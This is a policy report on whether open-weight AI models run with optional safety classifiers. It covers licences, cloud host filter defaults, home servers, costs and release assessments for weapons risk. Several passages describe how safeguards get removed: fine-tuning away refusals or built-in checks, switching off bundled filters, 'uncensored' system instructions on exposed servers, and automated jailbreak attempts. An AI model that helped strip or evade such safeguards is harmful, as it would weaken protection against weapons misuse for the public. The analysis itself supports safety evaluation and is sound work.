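### What the licences require

A developer can't install a filter on other people's machines, but it could require one in its licence. The terms of four recent models don't come close to doing so.

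| Model | Filter | Weapons use | Who could enforce the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Not required | Forbidden | Meta |
| gpt-oss | Not required | No specific ban; users must obey the law | OpenAI in theory, public authorities in practice |
| Muse Spark Open | Not mentioned in Meta's announcement | Not mentioned in Meta's announcement | Meta |
| Ergo | No requirement in Cornelißen's summary; bypassing the model's safeguards is forbidden | No specific ban in Cornelißen's summary | Amazon |

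Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires users to obey the law and follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). The policy forbids uses connected with nuclear applications or with activities covered by US laws on biological and chemical weapons. It also forbids intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. A firm that never downloaded Llama Guard would probably comply with both documents, since it had no classifier to remove. Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the model.

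OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict how people use the software. A brief usage policy requires only that users comply with applicable law. Building a weapon of mass destruction is already a serious crime in most countries, so the policy adds little to prosecutors' existing powers.

Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open describes a "Muse Model License" with limited commercial terms, under which many developers can use the model for free. Its safety section mentions an evaluation of the most severe risks and extra safety training, but no companion safety classifier. Meta says it added the training because of the particular risks of open weights.

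Ergo's licence includes a use policy with what Cornelißen calls the usual prohibitions, such as those against fraud and attacks on other people's systems. Using one of the altered versions on Hugging Face breaks the ban on bypassing safeguards, but running the official version without a guard does not appear to break it. The licence specifies no governing law or court, which could complicate a dispute with an operator in another country.

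One of Ergo's commercial terms might be more useful for safety than the use policy. A company that offers the model to others over a network needs a separate contract with Amazon if its total revenue, including that of affiliated firms, exceeds $20 million in twelve months. Amazon could require a filter in those contracts. Amazon would know the other party, and could ask for evidence that the filter was running and withdraw permission. Cornelißen mentions no such requirement, and one would not affect smaller hosts or people who run Ergo for themselves.

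NVIDIA has come closer to requiring a filter. The October 2025 version of its open model licence automatically ends a user's rights if the user disables a safety guardrail "contained in the Model" without substituting a substantially similar one (NVIDIA, 2025). A filter that NVIDIA publishes separately would probably fall outside this clause. But the licence defines "Model" to include software and configuration files, so a filter shipped in the same package might be covered. A developer could use similar wording to protect a bundled filter.

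NVIDIA's newer agreement, released in April (NVIDIA, 2026), has no equivalent. It grants an irrevocable licence that ends only if the user sues over patents or copyright. A developer that adopts these terms gives up even the legal means to object when someone disables a safeguard.

Even a strict clause would mainly influence companies. Usually only the licensor can enforce a licence, which means finding out about the breach, identifying the operator and going to court. These steps are realistic against a hosting company with customers and a reputation. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no public sign of the breach, and losing a software licence is unlikely to deter a person prepared to build a chemical weapon.

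### Tying the filter to the model

There are several proposals for making the classifier harder to leave out, by changing the default, the weights or the hardware.

The simplest approach is to bundle the classifier with the main model. A single download would contain both, and the serving program would start both unless the operator chose otherwise. In image generation, Hugging Face's Diffusers library already loads a safety checker with the original Stable Diffusion models by default, and users can turn it off in the settings.

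If the guard were on by default, it would run for careless operators who didn't bother to disable it, and the developer could supply a weapons rule, a threshold and a safe response to failed checks. The guard would add little to the size of a large model. Shieldstral's 7 GB download is about 1% of the size of the smallest version of Ergo. The addition would be much harder to accept for gpt-oss-20b, which runs in 16 GB of memory, because a guard that needs another 8 GB would raise the requirement by half.

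False positives are the other difficulty. A default filter limited to weapons of mass destruction might bother few ordinary users, but even Qwen3Guard, which allowed every everyday request in one test, flagged about a third of LatchBio's legitimate biology tasks. Laboratories would switch the filter off, and their instructions for disabling it would soon be public. A determined operator would need a few minutes at most to disable it, since the weights would still work without it.

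A second proposal builds the check into the main model's weights. The developer could train the model to classify each request before answering and to stop if the verdict is "unsafe". Models can often classify requests, as gpt-oss-120b did when Waibl and colleagues asked it to do only that. The operator would need no second download or connecting code, so even a careless operator would have the check.

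Against a determined operator, a check in the weights has the same weakness as refusal training. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to comply could also teach it to skip the verdict or to call everything safe. Researchers have tried to train safeguards that survive later fine-tuning, but Dombrowski and colleagues report that these methods have proved relatively brittle and that small changes in the fine-tuning settings can defeat them. A method that did hold up would be more valuable than any separate guard, because it would also work in copies held by hostile users.

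The most restrictive proposal would allow the model to run only on attested hardware, which can prove what software it has loaded. The developer would distribute the weights in encrypted form. At start-up, a protected part of the processor would compute a digital fingerprint of the loaded software and sign it with a secret key built into the chip. The developer's server would compare this with the fingerprint of an approved combination of model, guard and settings, and would release the key to decrypt the weights only if the two matched.

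An operator could not start the model without its filter by accident, and one determined to avoid the filter would have to break the hardware protection, steal a decrypted copy or use another model. This is a much higher barrier than the other two proposals offer, but if a single decrypted copy leaked, anyone could run it without the server and the protection would be permanently lost.

Such a model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, because people could not freely modify it or study its parameters, and the developer's server could refuse to start it. Amazon (2026), by contrast, promotes Ergo by saying that open weights put customers in control of their AI. Attestation might still suit a hospital or bank that wants to keep its data on its own machines and does not need to alter the model. It would not help with Llama 4, gpt-oss, Muse Spark Open or Ergo, because people have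 already downloaded their unencrypted weights.

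## Who runs guard models

Neither the software nor the licences require a guard model, so the protection guard models provide depends on how many operators choose to run one. The evidence on this is best for cloud platforms, which document their defaults. Evidence about companies consists mostly of names in product announcements, and evidence about people who run models at home comes from internet scans designed for other purposes.

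### Defaults on cloud platforms

An operator can use an open-weight model without owning the hardware. Hosts such as Microsoft, Amazon and Together AI run the model and charge by the token, and the operator builds a product on top of it. An operator who never thinks about filtering gets whatever filtering the host has set up.

The table compares five hosts and draws on Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Together AI's *Create chat completion*, Groq's *Model Deprecation* and Meta's *Moderations*.

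| Host | Filtering of open-weight models | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | On by default | Nothing, unless they want it off |
| Amazon Bedrock | Off until the customer sets it up | Create a guardrail and name it in each request |
| Together AI | Optional setting | Name a guard in each request |
| Groq | Separate guard model | Send each text to the guard with a written policy |
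| Meta's Llama API | Separate moderation service | Send each text to the service |

Other hosts, such as Fireworks and OpenRouter, may have different defaults.

Foundry is Microsoft's platform for running AI models, including open-weight ones such as Llama. In its older "classic" version, Microsoft filters the prompts and answers of all text models for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and checks prompts for attempts to trick the model. The violence category covers "weapons, guns, and related entities" but does not mention chemical or biological agents.

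The filter rates each text as safe, low, medium or high, and blocks anything rated medium or high. Microsoft's definitions of those two levels include harmful instructions, so the filter should stop a direct request for help making a weapon. The safe level covers the same subjects in journalistic, scientific and medical contexts. This lets historians and vaccine researchers discuss them, but the filter would probably also allow a dangerous question phrased as ordinary laboratory work.

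Customers who call a model through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API don't get the default filtering and have to add their own if they want it. Microsoft filters only the text for two Llama 3.2 models that also accept images. Customers can also turn filtering off for a single deployment, either when they create it or later. Some may need permission first, because Microsoft asks customers to register if they want approval to modify guardrails on models it sells.

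Amazon Bedrock is the comparable service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The customer builds a guardrail from several kinds of filter, including general content filters, blocked words and "denied topics", which could include weapons of mass destruction. The guardrail works only on requests that refer to it. According to a security check on haitmg.pl, a minor source, Bedrock does not apply guardrails to model calls by default.

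According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*, an administrator can enforce one guardrail across chosen accounts or a whole organisation, so it applies even if a programmer forgets to include it. AWS also updates the models behind the filters without any action by the customer.

In December 2023, the month Meta released the first Llama Guard, Together AI announced in *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) that customers could attach the guard to any of more than 100 open models by adding one parameter to the request. The parameter still existed in May 2026, but a request needed only a model name and the messages, and Together AI's sample code left the guard out.

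These pages are strong evidence of the default setting a new customer gets, but they don't show how many customers change it. Half or more of all deployments could use a setting other than the default, whether the filter starts on or off.

### The retirement of Llama Guard

Several hosts have stopped offering the best-known guard. Together AI's *Deprecations* lists five versions of Llama Guard that the company has removed from its pay-per-token service:

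- the original, in March 2025;
- Llama Guard 3, in December 2025;
- Llama Guard 2 and the image-reading version of Llama Guard 3, in February 2026;
- Llama Guard 4, on 25 August 2026.

Together AI also doesn't rent hardware by the minute for any of the five, so customers who still want to run one there must reserve hardware by the month. Virtue AI's guard, VirtueGuard, is also unavailable on the pay-per-token service, according to Together AI's *VirtueGuard Text Lite*. Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) records six new main models on that service between 15 October and 5 November, including Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3.1 Pro, but no new guard.

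Groq retired Llama Guard 4 on 5 March 2026, 23 days after emailing its users, and recommended gpt-oss-safeguard-20b instead. Llama Guard's standard prompt contains a category for weapons of mass destruction, while gpt-oss-safeguard checks only for what the customer's policy describes. A firm that switched using a policy covering only harassment and self-harm would have lost its weapons check, perhaps without noticing. Groq returns an error for any request to a retired model, so a firm that didn't switch would have been running its chatbot without a filter if its software passed texts whenever the check failed.

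Nebius, another host, lists Llama Guard 3 among the models it is retiring. AI/ML API resells access to many models, but its *Content Moderation Models* reports that no moderation models are currently available. NVIDIA still offers Llama Guard 4 as a trial service.

This may be routine, since hosts retire models constantly and Together removed dozens of main models from the same service in 2026. Customers may have moved to newer guards or started running their own. They can also have a general-purpose model judge each request, which worked well on plain weapons requests in tests by Waibl and colleagues. Low demand is another plausible explanation, but none of these hosts publishes usage figures for its guards. Using a guard on Together clearly takes more effort now, because customers can no longer add Llama Guard with a single parameter and have to find and connect a guard some other way.

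### Companies and online platforms

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, it said that SafetyKit, Tomoro, ROOST and the chat platform Discord had helped with early testing. Their involvement shows that experienced safety teams took the guard seriously enough to try it, but not that any of them went on to use it in a live product.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit founded in 2025 by technology companies, philanthropic organisations and academic institutions. According to Ollama's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), its purpose is to give organisations open-source safety tools and technical support. It worked with OpenAI for months to find out what developers needed, test gpt-oss-safeguard and write the documentation. It also runs an online community where safety teams share policies and test results. Because ROOST mainly helps other organisations adopt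 guards, its involvement is weak evidence of how many have adopted them.

The named testers may also have wanted a guard to moderate posts that people write to each other, rather than to check exchanges between users and an AI model, which is the use that matters for weapons. OpenAI's own examples both involve moderating posts. In one, a gaming forum wants to find posts about cheating, and in the other, a review site wants to find fake reviews. If Discord used gpt-oss-safeguard on every message its members sent each other, that very large deployment would still not stop any chatbot from answering a weapons request.

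The ready-made policies that OpenAI released through ROOST's community in March 2026 are meant for both uses. They cover six risks to teenagers, such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. None was written for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

AWS promotes Guardrails with two customers, the money-transfer company Remitly, which uses Bedrock for customer support, and the lift manufacturer KONE, which uses it for field service. Both run AI systems that a guard could protect, but the advertising doesn't show which filters they have turned on or whether the underlying model is open-weight. AWS also sells Guardrails for use with closed models from OpenAI and Google, so even a complete list of Guardrails customers would overstate the number of guarded open-weight deployments.

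### Servers run by individuals

People who run models at home often use Ollama, which offers gpt-oss-safeguard as a separate download with its own command. Downloading it does not connect it to any other model.

By default, an Ollama server accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, where researchers can find it. *Silent Brothers*, by the security research team SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, reports finding 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. An earlier Cisco scan found just over 1,100, about 20% of which were actively hosting models, but Cisco used a search engine for connected devices instead of months of repeated scanning.

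The larger figure overstates how many servers are in regular use. About 36% of the hosts appeared only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times produced nearly 76% of all observations. Home internet addresses often change, so some machines may have been counted more than once. SentinelLABS estimates that the persistent core is about 23,000 hosts.

At least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, had a standard "uncensored" instruction that tells the main model to ignore its safety training. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could see only instructions that servers revealed in their replies. The finding concerns refusals by the main model, not the use of guard models. A server with an "uncensored" instruction could still have a guard, although that would be an odd combination, and a server without the instruction may well have no guard.

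SentinelLABS describes the whole network as operating outside the guardrails that platforms provide by default. The big providers' filters do not cover home servers. But the researchers did not test whether individual hosts had their own filters, so the scan does not show what percentage of servers were guarded.

A similar scan could estimate how many operators have at least downloaded a guard model. SentinelLABS recorded which models each host had, most commonly two or three, and those lists could be searched for the names of guards. The published ranking by model family doesn't provide this count, because Llama Guard is a Llama model and could be counted in that family, the largest. Even a complete list of a host's models wouldn't show whether a guard was in use, since the code that sends each prompt to it usually runs in a separate application.

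The servers SentinelLABS found are also an unusual sample because their owners had opened them to the internet, in many cases perhaps by mistake. A scan can't find anyone who leaves Ollama's default setting alone, including people who run a model privately to hide what they ask it.

Home users might skip a guard partly because of the memory it needs. About 72% of the model files in the scan were in compressed 4-bit formats, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up about 4 GB. Adding Shieldstral, which needs about 8 GB, would triple the total. HaloGuard, at about 1.6 GB, would be much easier to fit.

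### Reasons for using or skipping a guard

Most of the reasons below come from companies that make or host guards, so they are better evidence of guards' drawbacks than of operators' decisions.

The percentage a guard adds to the bill depends mainly on the main model's price. Together AI's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page still lists a price of $0.20 per million tokens, although the pay-per-token service has ended. Suppose a user's prompt has 200 tokens, the answer has 500, and the guard's instructions and categories add 500 to each check. Checking the prompt takes 700 tokens and checking the prompt and answer together takes 1,200, so the guard processes 1,900 tokens per exchange. The table compares the guard's cost with that of three main models at Together's current prices.

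| Main model | Main model, 1,000 exchanges | Guard, 1,000 exchanges | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $5.40 | $0.38 | 7% |
| Muse Spark Open | $2.38 | $0.38 | 16% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | $0.33 | $0.38 | 115% |

A guard adds little to the bill for an expensive model but more than doubles the bill for a cheap one. A guard that reasons before each verdict costs even more. At launch, Groq charged the same price per token for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b, although it halves the price of input repeated across requests, such as the policy.

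Cloud platforms charge separately for filtering. When a Bedrock guardrail blocks a prompt, the customer pays for the check but not for the main model. When Microsoft's filter blocks a prompt or an answer, the customer pays for both the check and the main model.

The other technical complaint is delay. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal safety tool in the background, so that users do not have to wait and the company can still step in afterwards. This is a sensible compromise for spam or harassment, where removing content late still does some good, but a worse one for weapons instructions, which a user can copy immediately. Virtue AI's advertising for VirtueGuard emphasizes verdicts in 8 milliseconds and fewer false positives. These claims are weak evidence of performance, but they suggest that the company thinks customers care about speed and false alarms.

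How much false alarms matter depends on a service's traffic. Llama Guard 4 has an 11% false positive rate on English answers, so a service using it would block 1,100 of every 10,000 harmless ones. At the 2% rate that Waibl and colleagues found for everyday requests, it would block 200, which would still cause steady complaints. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* reports an average false positive rate of only 3% for seven other languages, but recall drops from 69% to 43%. A firm with mostly German- or Thai-speaking customers would therefore annoy fewer of them but get less protection.

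Writing the rules is also an obstacle. According to an OpenAI announcement, even experienced teams often struggle to turn general safety goals into precise instructions, because doing so requires knowledge of both the subject and AI. In the announcement, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that helped with the teen policies, says developers often start from scratch. Few software companies employ anyone with the knowledge a weapons policy requires.

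Guard models protect a firm's customers and its reputation. In a cloud security checklist, iCompaas recommends them for Bedrock agents partly because they help meet regulatory requirements, and lists false positives and slower responses as the drawbacks. Legal liability could be a strong motive for using guards, but a vendor's checklist can't show how often it is the deciding factor.

These reasons apply much more to guards against common problems than to guards against weapons of mass destruction. A company regularly sees abusive or embarrassing answers and benefits when a filter stops them. It may never receive a serious weapons request, so its weapons filter will appear to produce only false alarms. If the filter did prevent an attack, almost all the benefit would go to people who are not the company's customers. An operator that considers only its own interests would therefore tend to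 run a general filter and rely on whatever weapons coverage its categories include.

### Why downloads do not measure use

Download counts seem to offer a simpler measure: compare the downloads of a guard with those of the model it accompanies. But such a ratio would not show what share of the main model's users have a guard, for several reasons:

- One download can serve a single hobbyist or a product with millions of users.
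- A company that starts new servers every day may download the same model each time, and automated software tests can do the same.
- Customers of a cloud host download nothing, and users of Ollama can get their copy from Ollama's own collection.
- One guard can protect ten different main models.
- Researchers download guards to test them or to sort questions for a study.

The errors can make the ratio too high or too low, so nobody can correct it by assuming a bias in one direction. A sudden change in a guard's downloads might still be worth investigating, as long as someone checks that it did not come from one company's servers.

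### Measuring the guarded share

The hosts and scans described here don't show what share of open-weight model use passes through a guard. A study measuring that share should count an exchange as guarded only if a guard checked it, the guard's rules covered weapons of mass destruction, and a flag would have led the operator to block or review the text. This would exclude profanity filters and guards whose flags are logged but never read.

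Cloud hosts could supply the usage data that is easiest to collect. AWS charges separately for guardrails, and each request must name one unless an administrator enforces it, so AWS should be able to count guarded requests. Microsoft should know which deployments have the filter switched off. Both could publish percentages for open-weight models without revealing any customer's prompts, but they would also have to report which filter categories were active.

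Researchers would have to survey a random sample of companies that run models on their own servers and ask which guard they use, at what threshold, and what happens after a flag. Because some firms will describe the system they meant to build, the researchers should also visit a few, send harmless test texts that the guard ought to flag, and see whether anything happens.

Researchers could also draw a random sample of public code projects that load an open-weight model and check whether each one runs a guard on prompts or replies. Searching for a guard's name would not be enough, because a project can mention Llama Guard in its instructions and never call it. The sample would over-represent demonstrations and student projects, and it would miss filters that companies keep in private code or turn on in their hosting provider's settings.

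Home users are the hardest group to measure. A program such as Ollama could ask them for permission to report whether a guard model is connected, but the users of most concern would refuse.

The study should also report each group separately, because a substantial overall share could hide an almost complete absence of guards among people who run models for themselves. Suppose cloud hosts handle 70% of open-weight traffic with half of it guarded, companies' own servers handle 25% with a fifth guarded, and individuals handle 5% with 1% guarded. The overall share is then about 40%. If half of the individuals installed a guard, it would rise only to about 42.5%.

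## Whether release decisions and laws count the classifier

Developers have to decide whether to publish a model before they know how many operators will run a guard with it, so an assessment that relied on the guard would depend on a guess about that number. For the five releases in the table, the main evidence on misuse comes from sources other than the guard, although the developers give very different amounts of detail.

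| Release | Guard or filter from the developer | Main evidence on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | A filter in DeepSeek's own service | General safety tests, with and without the filter |
| gpt-oss (August 2025) | gpt-oss-safeguard, published in October 2025 | Tests of a version fine-tuned to be dangerous |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | "Additional guardrails" recommended, none named | Knowledge tests compared with other open-weight models |
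| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | None mentioned in the announcement | Thresholds in Meta's framework, after extra safety training |
| Beam (November 2026) | None among the reasons for its weapons rating | Capabilities, refusals and a small human trial, compared with other open-weight models |

### Meta after Llama Guard

In April 2025, Meta added Llama Guard 4 and two smaller models, which spot attempts to trick a system, to its online collection of Llama 4 models (Hugging Face, 2025). An operator browsing the collection would find the guard next to the main model.

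Meta's advice for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for home computers, is less specific. In the model card, as reproduced by Unsloth, a company that repackages models, Meta strongly recommends adding guardrails suited to each use but names none. Meta also describes tests of the model combined with "those safeguards" on inputs and outputs, without identifying them. The phrase may be left over from Meta's card for Llama 3.1, which had a nearly identical sentence that named Llama Guard 3.

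Muse Glimmer's companion model is meant to make it faster. This "drafter" proposes blocks of text for the main model to check, which roughly triples the speed on one Nvidia graphics card. Reflection also published a drafter with its model, Beam. Developers are evidently willing to publish and optimise a second model when users will notice the benefit.

Meta's weapons assessment of Muse Glimmer does not depend on a safety classifier. The company compared the model with others on six tests of biological and chemical knowledge, and Muse Glimmer scored below the much larger Kimi K3 on all six. Meta concluded that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats, and a separate set of tests on the obstacles that stop real attackers led to the same rating.

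Muse Spark is a harder case because Meta first offered it only as a hosted service. In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta could not rule out that public access would contribute materially to an attack. It then added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of possible attackers, and rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives the July version the same final rating, after several layers of safeguards. Meta could reasonably count these measures because it ran the service and users could not switch them off.

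A downloaded copy has no such monitoring. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which appears to be Muse Spark Open. Meta added safety training for the open version and announced in October that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. The extra training may have been enough. Meta may also have judged that similar capabilities were already available, or applied different thresholds, since the framework has a new name. The announcement does not make clear which explanation is right, and it refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

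The April tests partly support the idea that similar capabilities were already available. Muse Spark scored 50.0 on obstacles to biological attacks, compared with 56.3 for an unnamed open-source model, and 66.7 on obstacles to chemical attacks, compared with 53.3 for the same open model. Meta still rated its own model high risk before safeguards were applied. A developer's answer can therefore depend on whether it asks how dangerous a model is or how much danger the model adds to what people can already download.

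Meta has not withdrawn its older guards. In September 2026, the menu on its *Muse Spark 1.3* developer page still listed "Llama Protections" under safety. But Meta kept the weights of its strongest system, Muse Wonder, private. Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta can enforce this restriction, unlike a recommendation to run a guard.

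### Beam and the comparison with existing models

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a more detailed weapons assessment. The company rates Beam "Limited" for both biological and chemical weapons, meaning the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. For biology, it calls Beam's added contribution "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline."

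Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models and about twice the 31% that Reflection uses as a reference for human experts. Four other models scored at least 60%, so Beam's first place means little, but a user would still get expert-level answers to many such questions. Beam did less well on multi-step tasks with tools, ranking eleventh of 13 on two tests of handling DNA sequences.

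Reflection also tested refusals. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts in BioTIER, second to Muse Glimmer's 77.1%, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones. Gray Swan, an outside company, then ran an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts on each of 50 biological and 50 chemical scenarios. The attacker succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios in each field. This is a respectable result for refusal training, but a patient attacker could still succeed in many scenarios without changing the weights.

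The most direct evidence on uplift came from 20 people without a science education, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. They had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a virus that once caused a pandemic, and a subject-matter expert scored their plans. The average score was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, while one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

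Reflection's trial is too small to support its conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift. One success among ten users is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 40%, and the single high score came from the baseline model. The trial also had no group working without an AI model, so it could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but could not measure what either adds to ordinary internet research. It did not test laboratory skill either.

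Reflection justifies Beam's biological rating by arguing that people who want help with biological weapons can already get it from another model. If that is true, omitting a guard from Beam makes little difference to the total risk. Reflection's reasons don't involve a guard or a version of Beam fine-tuned for harm.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call comparison with the best existing model a moving target. If developers treat a gain of two percentage points over that model as immaterial, ten such releases could raise the best score by 20 points without any single assessment finding a material increase. A developer can avoid this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as people using only the internet, or by setting an absolute limit on dangerous capabilities.

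Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo are harder to classify. Operators of Large 4 can use Shieldstral, a guard from the same company, but that does not show whether Mistral counted the guard when it assessed Large 4. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets out a process for identifying, assessing and managing severe risks, but does not assess Ergo itself.

Reflection's argument for Beam would not automatically apply to Ergo, which is much stronger in at least one field. Amazon reports that Ergo scores 74.2% on one programming benchmark, compared with 42.0% for Beam and 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model. Amazon would need its own biological and chemical comparisons to make the same case.

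### Fine-tuning a model to be dangerous

For gpt-oss, OpenAI instead assumed that someone would try to make the model as dangerous as possible, and tried to do so itself before release. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the default gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" capability level for biological and chemical risks. But the default model refuses many requests, and an attacker could remove those refusals.

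OpenAI's separate 2025 paper on worst-case risks from open-weight models describes the procedure. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. To make it more capable as well, they then trained it on difficult biology tasks with access to a web browser. They compared the resulting model with OpenAI's "High" threshold, the company's closed model o3 and other open-weight models.

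The altered gpt-oss stayed below the threshold and generally did worse than o3. It was somewhat better at biology than existing open-weight models, but on most tests at least one of those models came close without similar training. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

A guard could not have affected this conclusion, because the researchers tested the altered model without a filter and OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard nearly three months after gpt-oss. If the test was sound, the release was acceptable whether or not anyone ever ran the guard.

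OpenAI made a similar assumption about the guard itself. In *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI advises people not to use the guard as a chatbot. It tested the guard's safety in chat anyway because anyone could use it that way, and a developer of open weights has to consider possible uses as well as intended ones.

Worst-case fine-tuning still has limits as a release test. The result depends on how well the developer's team can bring out dangerous abilities. OpenAI has very strong training methods, so its test probably exceeded what most attackers could manage in 2025, but tools improve and the published weights remain available. A small developer may also lack the staff and secure facilities to build a deliberately dangerous model.

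Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI relied on an internal framework without external oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon released models of similar ability without comparable tests. OpenAI did ask outside experts to comment on its method, but it made the release decision itself. An independent evaluator could repeat the test with its own fine-tuning, which would be more convincing than comments on the developer's method.

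### DeepSeek's results with and without a filter

DeepSeek reported its safety results with and without an external filter, which makes the filter's effect easy to see. The company's 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature* describes a two-stage "risk control system" around the model it hosts. Software first compares the user's message with a list of risky keywords. If there is a match, a second language model reviews the conversation to determine whether to withdraw the answer.

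The table shows the share of responses that DeepSeek classed as safe. The average covers six safety benchmarks.

| Test | Model alone | Model with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 35.0% | 89.3% |
| Average of six benchmarks | 85.9% | 95.0% |

On HarmBench, the filter cut the unsafe share from 65.0% to 10.7%, stopping about five-sixths of the failures. Averaged over the six benchmarks, that 54.3-point improvement adds about 9.1 points, which is essentially all of the rise in the average. The unfiltered model could therefore average 85.9% while failing one test most of the time.

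These figures do not measure protection against weapons misuse, because HarmBench combines requests about chemical and biological weapons with requests for cyberattacks, misinformation and copyrighted text. The filter might have caught nearly all the weapons requests or relatively few. A useful version of this table would have a row for each type of weapon and one for legitimate scientific questions.

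Even so, the format works well for open-weight releases. The filtered score applies to people using DeepSeek's own service, and the unfiltered score applies to anyone who downloads R1 and runs it without a filter. DeepSeek advised developers who build services on the open model to add comparable controls, and it did not present the filtered score as a property of the weights. A third column, for a version fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, would show the result for a determined misuser.

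### Should a guard count towards release?

Publishing a guard is worthwhile even if risk assessors give it no credit. Most operators don't want to help anyone build a weapon, but many lack the expertise to write a weapons policy. The main model's developer has often already hired specialists and tested dangerous requests, so it can share that work with little extra effort. Outsiders can also test a published guard. LatchBio found that several guards miss disguised biological hazards, which would have been much harder to discover if the guards had been available only inside closed services.

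A published guard can also help establish a norm. When a hosting company chooses not to use an available, inexpensive weapons filter, customers and regulators can reasonably ask why. Several hosts have retired Llama Guard, which suggests that such norms are fragile. A developer can strengthen them by recommending a particular guard with a tested weapons rule, which gives an operator much more to act on than "additional guardrails as appropriate" does.

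The objection to counting the guard as a reason to release is simple: a misuser who runs the model can leave it out. Suppose a developer reports that its guard catches 90% of weapons requests and reduces its risk estimate by 90%. The actual reduction in successful requests is

reduction = r × g × (1 − s)

where r is the guard's recall, g is the share of dangerous requests that pass through an active guard, and s is the share of blocked users who find an equally good substitute. If r is 90%, g is 30% and s is 80%, the reduction is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 5.4%. The 30% and 80% are invented, but a developer usually doesn't know either figure, and the measured 90% says nothing about them.

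Even 5.4% is better than nothing, which would justify publishing the guard, but not publishing a more dangerous main model on the assumption that the guard offsets the added danger. If a release would be unacceptable without the guard, the developer needs good evidence that the people of concern will encounter it. Download counts and the names of partner companies cannot provide that evidence.

Another reply is that refusal training has the same problem. Developers count refusals as a safeguard, although anyone with modest resources can remove them or download an altered copy of the model. To be consistent, developers should treat both refusals and classifiers with suspicion. Refusals deserve more credit against careless users because they are built into the weights and work without any action by the operator. But developers should credit neither safeguard against someone prepared to alter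 the model, which is the approach OpenAI takes in its fine-tuning test.

Some developers might stop making guards if release assessments ignored them, but developers can get credit for guards separately. A developer could decide whether to release the weights by testing the model without a guard and after malicious fine-tuning, then report how much the guard improves the safety of a hosted service. Hosts would have a reason to use a guard with good results, and the developer would have a reason to improve it, without either of them treating an optional guard as part of the model.

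A guard could properly support a decision to provide access in one situation, when the developer keeps the weights private and licenses the model only to hosts that must run an approved filter. The developer can then inspect the hosts and cut off those that break the agreement. This is no longer an open-weight release, and a developer that has made the weights public cannot return to this arrangement if the guard turns out to be little used.

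### What the laws require

European and American rules put the relevant duties on developers of powerful models. None of the three rules below explicitly requires every operator of an open-weight model to run a weapons filter.

| Rule | Who has the main duties | What it requires when users can omit a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk" that sign the code | Choose safeguards suited to the form of release, and allow for their being switched off |
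| California's SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a framework for assessing risks and the adequacy of safeguards |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a similar framework |

The EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties, but Constantin notes that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not they publish the weights.

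The European Commission published the code of practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance. Under its safety chapter, developers must assess risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Signatories must use safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, and take account of how they distribute the model. They must also leave a safety margin in case people circumvent or deactivate the safeguards.

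The code's examples of safeguards include filtering inputs and outputs, and offering tools that other people can use to reduce the model's risks. A published optional guard fits the second description. But the code requires signatories to account for safeguards being deactivated, so they should not treat the guard's laboratory recall as the protection it will provide after release. The developer of an open-weight model has to argue that the risk is acceptable even when users omit the guard. Under the code, the developer chooses which argument to make, subject to review by the EU's AI Office.

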